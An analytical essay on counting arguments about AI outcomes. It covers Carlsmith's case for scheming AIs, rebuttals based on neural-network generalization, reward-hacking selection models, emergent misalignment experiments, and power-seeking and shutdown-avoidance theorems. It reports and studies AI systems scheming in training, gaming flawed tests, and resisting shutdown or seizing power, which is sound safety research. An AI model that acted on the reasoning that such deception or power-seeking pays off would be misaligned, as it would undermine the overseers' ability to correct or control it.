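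*Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* agrees that a galaxy full of strange beings with incomprehensible hobbies could be wonderful. But it argues that most possible minds don't value variety or other minds, so a superintelligence with such a mind would probably take the resources that any other civilization needed. Soares illustrates this with a parable about an AI that fills galaxy after galaxy with elaborate puppet shows. No two shows are alike, but they have no audience, because creating an audience isn't the most efficient way to get more shows.

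There could also be an enormous number of good futures that still make up only a small share of all possible futures. If 10³⁰ of 10⁴⁰ possible futures were good, no one could ever list all the good ones, but they would be only one in ten billion. So a long list of appealing futures doesn't show that a large share of possible futures are good.

A better reason to think that good outcomes are a larger part of what is possible than they seem is that an AI could have extra values without losing the ones people care about. According to *On the fragility of values*, a world run by an AI with all the right values plus some unrelated ones could still be good, as long as meeting people's needs meant giving up little of what the unrelated values favor. An AI whose main goal was to make paperclips might still set aside a few galaxies for people if it also cared about them a little.

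Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that caring a little would be enough, because there are so many ways to care about people badly. An AI that wanted "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish without safeguards, until somebody wished for humanity to be destroyed. It might count nearly all life forms equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it might preserve us but edit us first, just as humans who love nature might still get rid of agonizing parasites. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has disputed that AIs would care so little about us that they would kill everyone. In an exchange with Soares collected in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly kind*, he accepted that an AI wouldn't automatically have broad, cosmopolitan values, but an AI can fall far short of those values and still leave people alive.

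### How good is good enough?

Whether good futures are rare depends on what counts as good. Manifold's prediction market *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* counts an outcome as "okay" only if it achieves at least 20% of the best attainable value and existing humans don't suffer death or another awful fate. This requirement is very different from human survival or human control. The table compares all three, assuming that value increases in proportion to the resources people or AIs put to good use.

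| Future | People survive | People keep control | At least 20% of the best attainable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and leaves people one comfortable planet | Yes | No | No |
| People build a happy civilization but never leave the solar system | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI takes over, spares everyone and fills the galaxies with the best possible lives | Yes | No | Yes |
| People keep control and fill the galaxies with the best possible lives | Yes | Yes | Yes |

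Moorhouse and MacAskill's *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025) estimates that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. If value grows in proportion to resources, even an ideal society that filled the whole Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what was possible, and one that never left the solar system would achieve far less. The same assumption implies that you should give up a guaranteed utopia in the solar system for a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction. Many people would take that as a reason to reject the assumption. Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider views on which value has an upper limit, but conclude that on most of them a near-best future is still hard to reach, for example because even a tiny amount of suffering can count heavily against a very large civilization.

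Readers argued about the 20% requirement in *Arguably the most important topic about which a prediction market has yet been run*. One asked why 0.00002% wouldn't be okay, which by Forethought's count would be about 4,000 galaxies. Another thought it disingenuous to call a bad outcome extraordinarily likely if "bad" included hundreds of galaxies of flourishing humans. Someone defended 20% as "arbitrary and personal", the level at which they would stop looking for something better. That is a reasonable way to choose a goal, but a high probability of missing it shouldn't frighten people who mainly want their children to live.

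Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model that shows how much the share of good futures depends on the threshold for "good". The value of the future is the product of several independent factors, such as how well society treats digital minds, and each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth 1/2⁵, or about 3% of the maximum. Fewer than one future in a thousand reaches half the maximum, and only 2.4% reach a fifth of it. But 49% reach a hundredth of it, and a future at that level could still be wonderful.

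The model's result also depends on its five factors being independent. If all five always had the same value, 28% of futures would reach a fifth of the maximum, instead of 2.4%. *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures* criticizes the model for leaving out futures that are worse than nothing, since none of its factors can fall below zero.

These differences also appear in people's estimates. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports that Christiano gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI and a 22% chance of an AI takeover, but roughly even odds that humanity irreversibly messes up its future. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* separates death from loss of control more sharply, arguing that a takeover would kill a large fraction of people but probably not everyone.

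MacAskill's estimates are even further apart. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he puts the existential risk from AI at 1 to 10%, depending on the definition, but expects people to ruin the future even if they make AI share their goals. He used to think that if humanity survived, the future would achieve on average less than 1% of its potential value. He raised this to between 5 and 10% after considering how people might deliberately aim for a very good future or bargain their way to one.

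## Whether a small share of possibilities means a small probability

Suppose you accept that good futures are a small part of what is possible, by whatever standard of "good" you prefer. It's tempting to conclude that a good future is improbable. That would be a counting argument, and for superintelligence it goes roughly like this:

1. A superintelligence will end up with one of an enormous number of possible aims.
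2. Only a tiny share of those aims would lead to a future that people would be glad of.
3. Therefore, unless there is a strong reason to expect one of those aims, the future will probably be bad.

Premise 2 is about a share, but the conclusion is about a probability. To get from one to the other, you have to assume something about how likely each aim is. If one aim in a million is good and all aims are equally likely, the chance of a good one is one in a million. If each good aim is instead a million times as likely as each bad one, the chance is about 50%. In general, if a share s of the aims is good and each good aim is w times as likely as each bad one, the chance of a good aim is ws / (ws + 1 − s). Calculating this chance requires w as well as s, and you can get at most s by counting aims.

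Some creationists make a similar leap when they calculate that almost none of the possible amino acid sequences form a working protein and conclude that evolution could never have found one. Gyges replies in *Counting Arguments and AI* that mutations make small changes to existing proteins, rather than assembling whole ones at random, and that helpful changes tend to spread. The proteins people use to see red and green are about 96% alike, so mutations can fairly easily turn one into the other, however many useless sequences there are.

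Gyges accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of the same mistake, quoting their claim that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Although the phrase does sound like a description of a random draw, their case also depends on how badly developers aim, which is a claim that w is small. Pointing out that w could be large doesn't refute that claim.

### Bertrand's chords

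The simplest assumption is that w equals 1, and the usual justification is the principle of indifference. The man with the lottery ticket misapplied that principle, even though it's obvious which possibilities to count in a lottery. In the late 1880s, the mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed that in other problems it can be unclear which possibilities to count.

Draw a circle, and inside it an equilateral triangle whose corners touch the circle. A chord is a straight line that joins two points on the circle. If you choose a chord at random, what is the chance that it is longer than a side of the triangle? Here are three ways to choose:

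- **Pick the two ends at random.** Turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first end. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if its other end lands on the arc opposite. The probability is 1/3.
- **Pick a distance from the center at random.** Choose any radius, choose a point along it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. If you turn the triangle so that one side also crosses this radius at a right angle, it does so exactly halfway along. The chord is longer if your point is on the inner half. The probability is 1/2.
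- **Pick the chord's midpoint at random.** Choose any point inside the circle and draw the chord that has its middle there. It is longer than a side if the point is less than half a radius from the center. The points that close to the center form a smaller circle with a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

Each method treats the possibilities equally, but in a different respect. If you spread the midpoints evenly over the circle, most of them land more than half a radius from the center, because that region has a larger area. If you spread their distances from the center evenly, only half of them land there.

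According to *The Principles of Probability* (2025), the principle of indifference requires only that rotating the circle make no difference here. For any number from 0 to 1, some way of choosing chords meets this requirement and gives that number as the answer.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1973 that Bertrand's problem has a single answer. He noted that the problem doesn't mention the circle's size or position, so the answer shouldn't depend on them. He imagined throwing straws at the circle from far away, which gives 1/2. But Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, showed that Jaynes's method can also produce the other two answers, depending on the physical procedure you imagine. For example, a dart that marks the chord's midpoint gives 1/4. The philosopher Shackel had already concluded in 2007 that the paradox was unresolved and still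 refuted indifference as a general principle.

*Against Self-Location* (Adlam, 2024) treats the principle as a rule of thumb that works when the possibilities you count match the process that produces the result. Suppose you want to know how often a needle dropped on a wooden floor will land across a crack. It's reasonable to treat every angle as equally likely if someone drops the needle without looking, but not if they are aiming for the cracks. To find out which is true, you have to learn how the person drops it or watch them do it many times, because you can't work that out from a list of the positions in which the needle could land.

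### Three ways to count an AI's aims

As with chords, there are several ways to treat an AI's possible aims equally. The most obvious is to list the goals it might have and give each the same probability. In a comment on Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), a reader imagined such a list in alphabetical order, starting with aardvarks and abacuses. Helpfulness is a single entry, so its probability is almost zero. But, as with any partition, someone else could split helpfulness into a billion entries and get a very different result.

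You could instead treat each aim as a computer program and give more weight to shorter programs. If you wrote a program by flipping a coin for each binary digit, or bit, any particular program of n bits would come up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. An aim that takes 20 bits to write would then be about a billion times as likely as one that takes 50. This favors simple aims, and a full description of what people value would probably be long. But a program's length depends on the programming language. If the language had a single instruction for "what this person wants", a friendly aim could be very short. An AI that has learned from human writing might already contain something like that instruction.

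The reader with the alphabetical list thought that these two methods give much the same result, because "The goal is" is shorter than "The goal is helpfulness". If a program stops after "The goal is", and the AI reads whatever random bits come next in its memory, its goal is in effect a random draw from the list.

The remaining method is to count settings of a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the network's behavior. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated that setting all the weights of a small language model, Pythia 31M, at random would have a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of producing a network that behaves almost exactly like the trained model. Many other settings might work just as well, so the chance of getting some working language model is higher. But nobody would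 use either probability to forecast whether training will succeed.

Some behaviors occupy a far larger share of the possible weights than others. Scherlis and Belrose found that networks that did badly on new data occupied smaller regions than networks that did well. They compare the relationship between weights and behavior to the distortion in a map. Many world maps show Greenland almost as big as Africa, so you can't judge its share of the world's land from its share of the map. Similarly, you can infer little about a behavior's share of the possible weights from its share of a list of behaviors. Nobody knows what share of the weights that produce a superintelligence would produce a friendly one.

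### Carlsmith's argument about scheming

The counting argument is harder to dismiss if it already accounts for some effects of training. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) makes such an argument about schemers, AIs that perform well in training as part of a strategy for getting power later. He counts only the aims that would lead an AI to score well.

Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins. An AI that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific aim to score well. It could want the coins, something that nearly always goes along with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, as long as it expected that scoring well now would help achieve it. So among the possible AIs that score well, there are in some sense more schemers than non-schemers. If nothing else made either kind more likely, training would probably produce a schemer.

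Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument. He doesn't fully accept it, because training might be more likely to produce one kind of system than the other. He compares it to guessing where Bob went for dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants and one Mexican restaurant. If Bob picks a restaurant at random, there is a 91% chance that he ate Chinese food. If he picks a cuisine first and you don't know which he prefers, the chance is 50%. If you don't know which way he chooses, you might average the two and say about 70%.

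Carlsmith gives more weight to a vaguer version, the "hazy counting argument". He argues that there seem to be lots of ways for an AI to end up scheming and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training will avoid it. He admits that this is unprincipled and informal, and that the space of possible goals isn't well defined and may be infinite, in which case you can't literally count them.

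Carlsmith's estimate was about 25%, for an AI somewhat better than humans, trained with the basic methods of the time on long and varied real-world tasks, and assuming it would pursue goals coherently and understand its own situation. In *Summing up "Scheming AIs" (Section 5)*, he says he pulled this number from his gut. Schemer-like goals struck him as scarily common among possible goals, but the idea that a real system was scoring well because it wanted power later seemed to him a specific story that required several things to be true at once.

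### Why neural networks don't just memorize

Belrose and Pope answered Carlsmith with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. A neural network must do something quite specific to give right answers to questions it hasn't seen, whereas one that has merely memorized its training data can do anything on those questions. So there are many more ways to memorize than to learn, and by this argument you should expect training to produce networks that memorize.

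Belrose and Pope work through the numbers for a network learning to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers to each. The researchers who ran this experiment trained the network on 992 questions, leaving 99,999,008 others. Those can be answered in 19,999^99,999,008 ways, which is more than 10^430,000,000. Only one of these ways is entirely right, and the share that is at least half right was too small for Belrose and Pope's software to calculate. If training picked one at random, the network would almost certainly get nearly every new question wrong. But it learned to answer questions it hadn't seen.

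Networks can fail in this way. Belrose and Pope describe work in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on new data. The networks were nearly perfect on their training data but got less than 53% right on new data, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training produced a network that got 98.5% right, even though the bad networks' weights were usually close to its own.

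Several readers objected that the parallel argument should count settings of the weights instead of lists of answers. Many settings produce a simple rule such as addition, while far fewer produce any particular jumble of wrong answers, so counting settings should lead you to expect networks to learn. Belrose's later work with Scherlis on the size of these regions of weight space supports this. The objection is a good one, but it also means that pessimists can't argue that schemers are likely just because they could want so many things. They have to show that schemers take up more of the weight space than non-schemers, which nobody has done.

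A reader of Belrose and Pope's essay brought up an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023), who trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the AI learned to go right instead of to get the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places in just a couple of percent of the training games, the problem went away. So a network can pick up the wrong aim when two aims fit its training equally well. But countless bizarre aims would also have fitted the modified games, and the AI didn't learn any of those.

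Another reader thought this evidence wouldn't carry over to a much more capable system, because an AI that understood its training could give the right answers whatever its aims. Changing the games then wouldn't rule out any aims. The AI in the coin game was far too simple to do this.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI's goals are the right thing to count. The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested applying the principle of indifference only to whatever explains everything else. This would favor counting goals if an AI had a separate slot for its goal and a general-purpose engine that could pursue anything in the slot. Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to produce such a design, because keeping an engine ready for every possible goal would be inefficient. On their view, an AI has many habits suited to particular situations, and "goal" is a label that people apply to the resulting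 behavior. Carlsmith replied that goals do explain some behavior in a straightforward way. For example, people buy a ticket to New York because they want to go there. If an AI planned like that, its goals would explain its behavior too.

### Was it reasonable to expect memorization?

Carlsmith's main reply was that a forecast can be reasonable and still turn out to be wrong. Before anyone had trained large networks, it made sense to put a substantial probability on memorization. Learning that memorization doesn't happen isn't necessarily evidence about scheming.

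Carlsmith uses Bob again to explain this. Suppose Bob's town also has ten times as many movie theaters as golf courses. You guess that he spent last weekend at the movies, but he played golf. That tells you very little about whether he prefers Chinese or Mexican food. You would learn more if you heard that he had sought out a Mexican restaurant in another town full of Chinese ones. So Carlsmith wants to know which property favored by training explains why networks don't memorize, and whether schemers lack it. If that property is consistent behavior on old and new data, a schemer might have it, since it pursues the same goal in both.

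Carlsmith also pointed out that people can't do without something like the principle of indifference. If one of the thousand people in a town is a murderer and you know nothing else, you will probably give each person about a one in a thousand chance of being the murderer, even though nobody designed the town to work like a fair die. Belrose and Pope hadn't explained why this reasoning is sensible but counting an AI's possible aims is not.

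The failed forecast about memorization seems to be some evidence against predicting the results of training by counting functions. Networks have learned general patterns in thousands of different tasks, so this method has a terrible record. But nearly all of these tasks test whether a network gives good answers, while the dispute about schemers is about why it gives them.

Belrose and Pope's own estimate, that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, is therefore hard to justify on these grounds. Rejecting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it but doesn't provide a reason to rule it out. They did offer some positive evidence, such as that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer would have to change its behavior dramatically in response to subtle cues. But they discussed this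 evidence only briefly, and it would have to be very strong to support such a low estimate.

### Legs

In 2026, some defenders of the counting argument granted that no single way of weighing an AI's aims is correct, but argued that this matters little because friendly aims will be rare under almost any weighting unless a lot of specific information is built into it. In their example, if the parameters of a huge network were set at random, a few of the possible settings would produce a superintelligence, and only a tiny fraction of those would be friendly.

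This is a better argument than counting the entries on a list. If every reasonable way of choosing a chord gave an answer below 1/2, you could say that the chord is probably shorter than the side, even without knowing the exact probability. But the claim that almost all weightings agree relies on counting weightings, which has the same problem as counting outcomes.

Skeptics offered an example from biology. Of all the possible genomes that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, and most would produce little more than a blob of brain. Yet mice, dogs and people all have legs, because in many environments animals that can get around leave more offspring. Someone who only counted genomes would wrongly conclude that intelligent animals almost never have legs, because the count leaves out selection.

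The evolution of legs, like that of wings, shows that a process can reach a narrow target, but it doesn't show that AI development will produce friendly AIs. Evolution favored legs because they helped the animals that had them. Friendliness will be common among AIs only if something in the way people build them favors it just as reliably.

Training supplies a huge amount of specific information about people, which the defenders' own argument allows for. Gyges suggests that it would be harder to build an intelligent system without such information, since you would have to leave out at least all of language. An AI could still learn everything about human values without adopting them. But anyone arguing that it won't adopt them has to discuss training, because you can't infer much about a trained network from one with random weights.

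### How far training can move the odds

The counting argument can give a starting probability, which you should then adjust using evidence about training. Carlsmith uses his own name to show how large the adjustment can be. Before he introduces himself, you should think it very unlikely that his name is Joseph Carlsmith, because there are so many other names, but once he tells you, you should be nearly certain.

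Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, a ratio that Carlsmith made up. That is more than a million trillion trillion to one. If each step of training halves the odds of ending up with a schemer, the odds are even after 100 steps, and after 110 a schemer is about a thousand times less likely than a non-schemer. As Carlsmith understood it, a very large training run might take more than a million steps.

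A much weaker preference would also be enough. If each step reduced the odds of a schemer by only 0.01%, the odds would be even after about 693,000 steps. But if training had no preference, the odds of a schemer would be the same after a million steps, and if it slightly favored schemers, they would rise.

So the result depends far more on whether training distinguishes schemers from other systems than on how many possible schemers there are. It might not distinguish them, because a schemer is by definition trying to score well. Carlsmith mainly hopes that scheming takes extra reasoning, which would lower the AI's score by using effort it could have put into its task. The arithmetic also works only if the preference operates throughout training. Carlsmith is more worried about cases where training produces a schemer-like goal early and then fails to remove it.

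### What training selects for

Developers can only reward what they can measure. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes an AI that writes code and is rewarded for passing tests and for pleasing a second AI that grades its work. If some of the tests contain mistakes, an AI that only wants to write correct code will sometimes fail them, and an AI that wants to pass every test, right or wrong, will score higher. So when the reward is flawed, the motives developers intended are not the ones training favors most. The AI could still end up with the intended motives, because other things also affect what it learns.

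The post describes three kinds of motive that could score equally well. An AI might care about the reward itself or something very close to it, it might be a schemer, or it might have a patchwork of narrower motives that each work in some situations and together earn a high score. According to the post, an AI that cares about reward is somewhat likely to keep doing what gets rewarded, a schemer would seek power, and a patchwork could do almost anything, including behave much as it did in training. The follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, says that nearly identical behavior in training can lead to "radically different outcomes" afterwards, depending on the motive behind it. It also acknowledges an important omission, that a capable AI might change its motives by thinking about them.

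If several motives score equally well, you can't predict from the score which one an AI will have. You need to know which are easier for training to reach, and counting possibilities could become relevant again there. The original post remarked that there are vastly more possible schemers than reward-seekers. One reader objected that such counts mean nothing unless you connect them to what neural networks tend to learn.

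There is some evidence about what today's language models tend to learn. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model first learns from text to imitate many different characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to. If this is right, the possibilities to count are closer to the characters in human writing than to all possible minds. That would make an AI with incomprehensible goals less likely, though human writing also includes many malicious characters. It's less clear how much of the assistant character would remain after far more training on tasks where only results count.

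Later training can also bring out a character that nobody wanted. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow task starts behaving badly in unrelated situations. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behavior. Models that were about equally misaligned overall could misbehave in very different ways. One narrow change can affect many of an AI's traits, which is evidence against treating them as independent draws. But the traits don't all change together, so you can't predict the whole pattern from a single score.

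The effect is also fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples at first appeared to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, largely because the responses in the training data differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning the same, they could make models misaligned, realign them and make them misaligned again. If a detail as minor as response length can change the result this much, it will be very difficult to forecast a future system's aims from a general description of its training.

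## What can be predicted about agents whose goals are unknown

Even if nobody can predict a superintelligence's goals, some of its behavior may be predictable. You can predict that nearly everyone boarding an international flight has a passport without knowing why they are traveling, because almost any trip abroad requires one. Similarly, if almost any goal would lead a superintelligence to do the same dangerous thing, people could know it was dangerous without knowing its goal.

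Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same means. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro proposed a version in 2008, and Bostrom gave the best-known statement in 2012. He argued that some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's current goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. For example, an AI whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi can't do so if somebody switches it off, and it will calculate fewer of them if somebody gives it a different goal. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined that an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis might turn the whole planet, including the people on it, into computers.

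### Two doors

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors and can't come back. The first door leads only to outcome A, while the second lets the agent choose between B, C and D. You know nothing about its preferences, so you apply the principle of indifference and treat each of the four outcomes as equally likely to be its favorite. The probability that its favorite is behind the second door is 3/4, and if it is there, the agent will choose that door as long as it can work out how to get what it wants. You still have no idea whether it will end up with B, C or D. If there were 99 outcomes behind the second door, the probability that its favorite is among them would be 99%.

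This forecast assumes that the agent cares about the differences between B, C and D. If they are the same room with three different wallpapers, and the agent doesn't care about wallpaper, the second door offers it only one outcome and the probability falls to 1/2. Any forecast made by counting outcomes depends on how they are divided. Here they should be divided by the differences that matter to the agent, which are hard to identify without knowing its goals.

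### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) developed the first formal theory of this tendency. It defines the power of a position as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose the value of each outcome to the agent is a random number between 0 and 1. The single outcome behind the first door is worth 1/2 on average. Behind the second door the agent can choose the best of three outcomes, which is worth 3/4 on average, so the second door gives it more power. An agent can have power in this sense without controlling anyone else.

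Their theory covers agents that move between a finite number of states and get a reward in each one. The power of a state s is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

The average is over possible reward functions. V\*(s) is the total reward that a perfect agent would collect starting from s, with each reward multiplied by γ, a number less than 1, for every step of delay. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which Turner and colleagues subtract because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

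To define what "most" goals favor, "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" takes any reward function and considers every way of reshuffling its rewards among the states. Suppose one action leads to a copy of everything another action leads to, plus something more. Under certain conditions on how the two sets of states connect, at least as many reshufflings favor the action with more options as favor the other. A similar result covers shutdown, for agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. In Pac-Man, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of other situations. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, including ones that look nothing like the game's own score.

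"At least as many" could mean exactly half. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved a stronger result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. In simple cases, if one side has n times as many outcomes as the other, at least n reshufflings favor the larger side for every one that favors the smaller. For the two doors, n is 3, which again gives 3/4. In a simplified Pac-Man with three outcomes, death, a cherry and an apple, there are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0. Death has the highest value in two of them, and a piece of fruit does in the other four.

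An action that gives an agent more power isn't always its most likely choice. Turner and colleagues describe a case where one route gives access to three final states and a more direct route gives access to only two of them. An agent with random goals takes the more direct route two-thirds of the time, because the route that gives more power would be a detour.

The theorems in the earlier paper cover only agents that play perfectly, which no real system does. Turner and Tadepalli showed that an agent need only be "retargetable", meaning roughly that you could change its settings so that it pursued a different outcome. They illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult adventure game. DQN, an older learning algorithm, couldn't leave the first room under any of the reward functions they considered, so it had no tendency to leave. An algorithm that explores better can learn to leave,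 and most reward functions will give it a reason to. They speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, so the tendency to seek power would get stronger as AI improves. Turner has since written on his website, TurnTrout, that the focus on perfect play is misleading for thinking about AI alignment, and that the later paper has a better chance of applying to realistic systems.

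### When more power is better for any goal

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, set out to prove something more general, without assuming that the agent collects rewards step by step. His agents face a finite series of choices and chance events, and choose whatever gives them the highest expected value. To represent complete ignorance about an agent's goals, he draws them at random from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

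- **Symmetric:** swapping the values of any two outcomes doesn't make a set of preferences more or less likely.
- **Regular:** every range of possible preferences has some chance of occurring.
- **Almost surely non-uniform:** there is zero probability that the agent values all outcomes equally.

Tarsney describes a position by the lotteries it offers. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B. He compares positions in four ways and proves a different result for each.

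| What the stronger position offers | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the weaker one offers, and more | More likely to choose the stronger position |
| Every lottery the weaker one offers, with room to change the odds in any direction | Certain to choose the stronger position |
| A copy of the weaker one's lotteries with the outcomes relabeled, and more | At least as likely to choose the stronger position |
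| A relabeled copy, with room to change the odds in any direction | More likely to choose the stronger position |

The result in the second row is certain because an agent in the stronger position can always improve on the best lottery in the weaker one by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Money, energy or computing power might give an agent this kind of advantage, since they improve its chances with nearly any goal.

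Tarsney also thinks the first two results explain why survival is useful. An agent that survives can choose to do nothing, which would leave the world roughly as it would have been if the agent had been destroyed. Survival therefore keeps that outcome available and usually adds others. Free information is useful for a similar reason, because an agent can ignore what it learns and act as it would have without it.

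However, Tarsney proved that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent will probably choose. A change to the two-door example shows why. Suppose that an agent that takes the second door gets B, C or D at random instead of choosing among them. If the agent is easy to please, and values three of the four outcomes at 1 and the other at 0, it takes the second door only when A is the bad outcome, so the probability that it does is 1/4. If it is hard to please, and values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, it takes the second door unless A is the good outcome, so the probability is 3/4. Both assumptions about its preferences treat the four outcomes symmetrically, but they lead to opposite forecasts.

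The thesis is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of getting near-absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Almost any agent would find such power attractive unless its other prospects were already very good or the attempt required great sacrifices. Tarsney thinks the thesis might be of relatively little predictive use in a world of many competing powers, where nobody could get close to absolute power and trying would be dangerous.

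### Wanting power and paying for it

Something can be useful to have without being worth the trouble of getting. Gallow (2024) points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that a billion dollars might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the money less than the time it would take, and he might fail. In stating instrumental convergence, Bostrom infers what an agent will probably pursue from what would help it. Gallow thinks this is a bad inference, and that forecasts about AI depend on the claim about what agents will probably pursue.

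The agent is less likely to choose the second door if that door might fail. Suppose again that each outcome is worth a random number between 0 and 1, but the second door works only with probability s and otherwise gives the agent something worth 0. The agent then chooses the second door with probability 3/4 × s. If the door works two-thirds of the time, that probability is 1/2. Even with a million outcomes behind the second door, the probability would be only about s, so an agent with a 10% chance of gaining almost unlimited choice would try for it about 10% of the time.

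The result is very different for an agent that is hard to please. If only one of the million-odd outcomes is worth anything to it, that outcome almost certainly isn't A, so the agent has nothing to lose and will take the 10% gamble nearly every time. The danger therefore depends a lot on whether an AI would find life without power almost worthless. People who expect an AI to want the whole universe arranged in one particular way are imagining this kind of agent.

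Gallow gives a random agent preferences that are independent between outcomes and have the same average for each. In a single decision with no later choices, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. The result for the original two doors is different because the agent gets to choose again after going through the second one. In a series of decisions, Gallow finds that the agent is more likely to make choices that lead to further choices. If someone offers it a different prize every day until it accepts one, it will probably turn down the first. He also finds a bias toward actions that leave less to chance and, in many decisions, a bias toward keeping its current goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the general claim that rational agents will preserve their goals, arguing that being rational about means doesn't require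 it.

A preference for having more choices can make an agent less likely to survive. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Other things being equal, a random agent is likely to play, because most of its available plans begin with playing.

Gallow and Tarsney disagree about survival partly because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney says that a surviving agent could do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed, which assumes that the agent doesn't care how the result came about. Gallow allows that it might. If being alive and idle is a different outcome from being dead, survival no longer makes available every outcome that destruction does, and the first two rows of the table don't apply. Gallow's description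 seems more realistic, because a real agent could care about its own actions. But if it cares only slightly about them and a great deal about the rest of the world, Tarsney's conclusion will still be approximately right.

Gallow also stresses that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. If you ask him for a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he probably won't say either. He is also unsure whether these biases would make an AI more likely to kill everyone. People could take away some of an AI's future choices, but they also create many of the situations in which it would have choices to make.

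### From open options to disempowered people

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the case for catastrophe needs an even stronger thesis than the one Gallow examined. Many AIs would have to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. It wouldn't be enough for them to find power useful or to pursue some of it. Money, for example, would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

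The common claim that AIs will be misaligned does not bridge this gap, because an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned without threatening anyone. To be catastrophic, an AI would have to care far too little about people keeping control, or care so much about something else that it outweighed everything people could lose. Thorstad doubts that training would produce such an extreme error in a system that understands morality well. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumors in order to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do, because an AI with any goals can answer a hypothetical question correctly without sacrificing them.

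Thorstad also argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues show that many reward functions favor avoiding shutdown, not that they favor disempowering humanity, and that an AI could do one without the other. Turner and colleagues did suggest that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but only as a conjecture, and they wrote that their results don't prove that superintelligent AIs will seek power.

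Thorstad tests the theorems with a place called Dreamland. Suppose that instead of switching an AI off, you send it to a large network of harmless states, which it can move around but never leave, and where it does things like counting sheep. If there are enough of these states, the same kind of theorem shows that most reward functions favor going to Dreamland. If this would work, there is an easy way to get rid of a dangerous AI. If it wouldn't, because any sophisticated agent would regard one way of counting sheep as much like another, then you can't learn much about an AI's behavior by counting the states it could reach.

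The second possibility is much more plausible, for the same reason that an agent might not care about wallpaper. But an AI that wanted something in the outside world would still have a reason to avoid both Dreamland and shutdown, because either would stop it from getting what it wanted. Dreamland therefore undermines the counting but not this more ordinary reason for AIs to resist being switched off.

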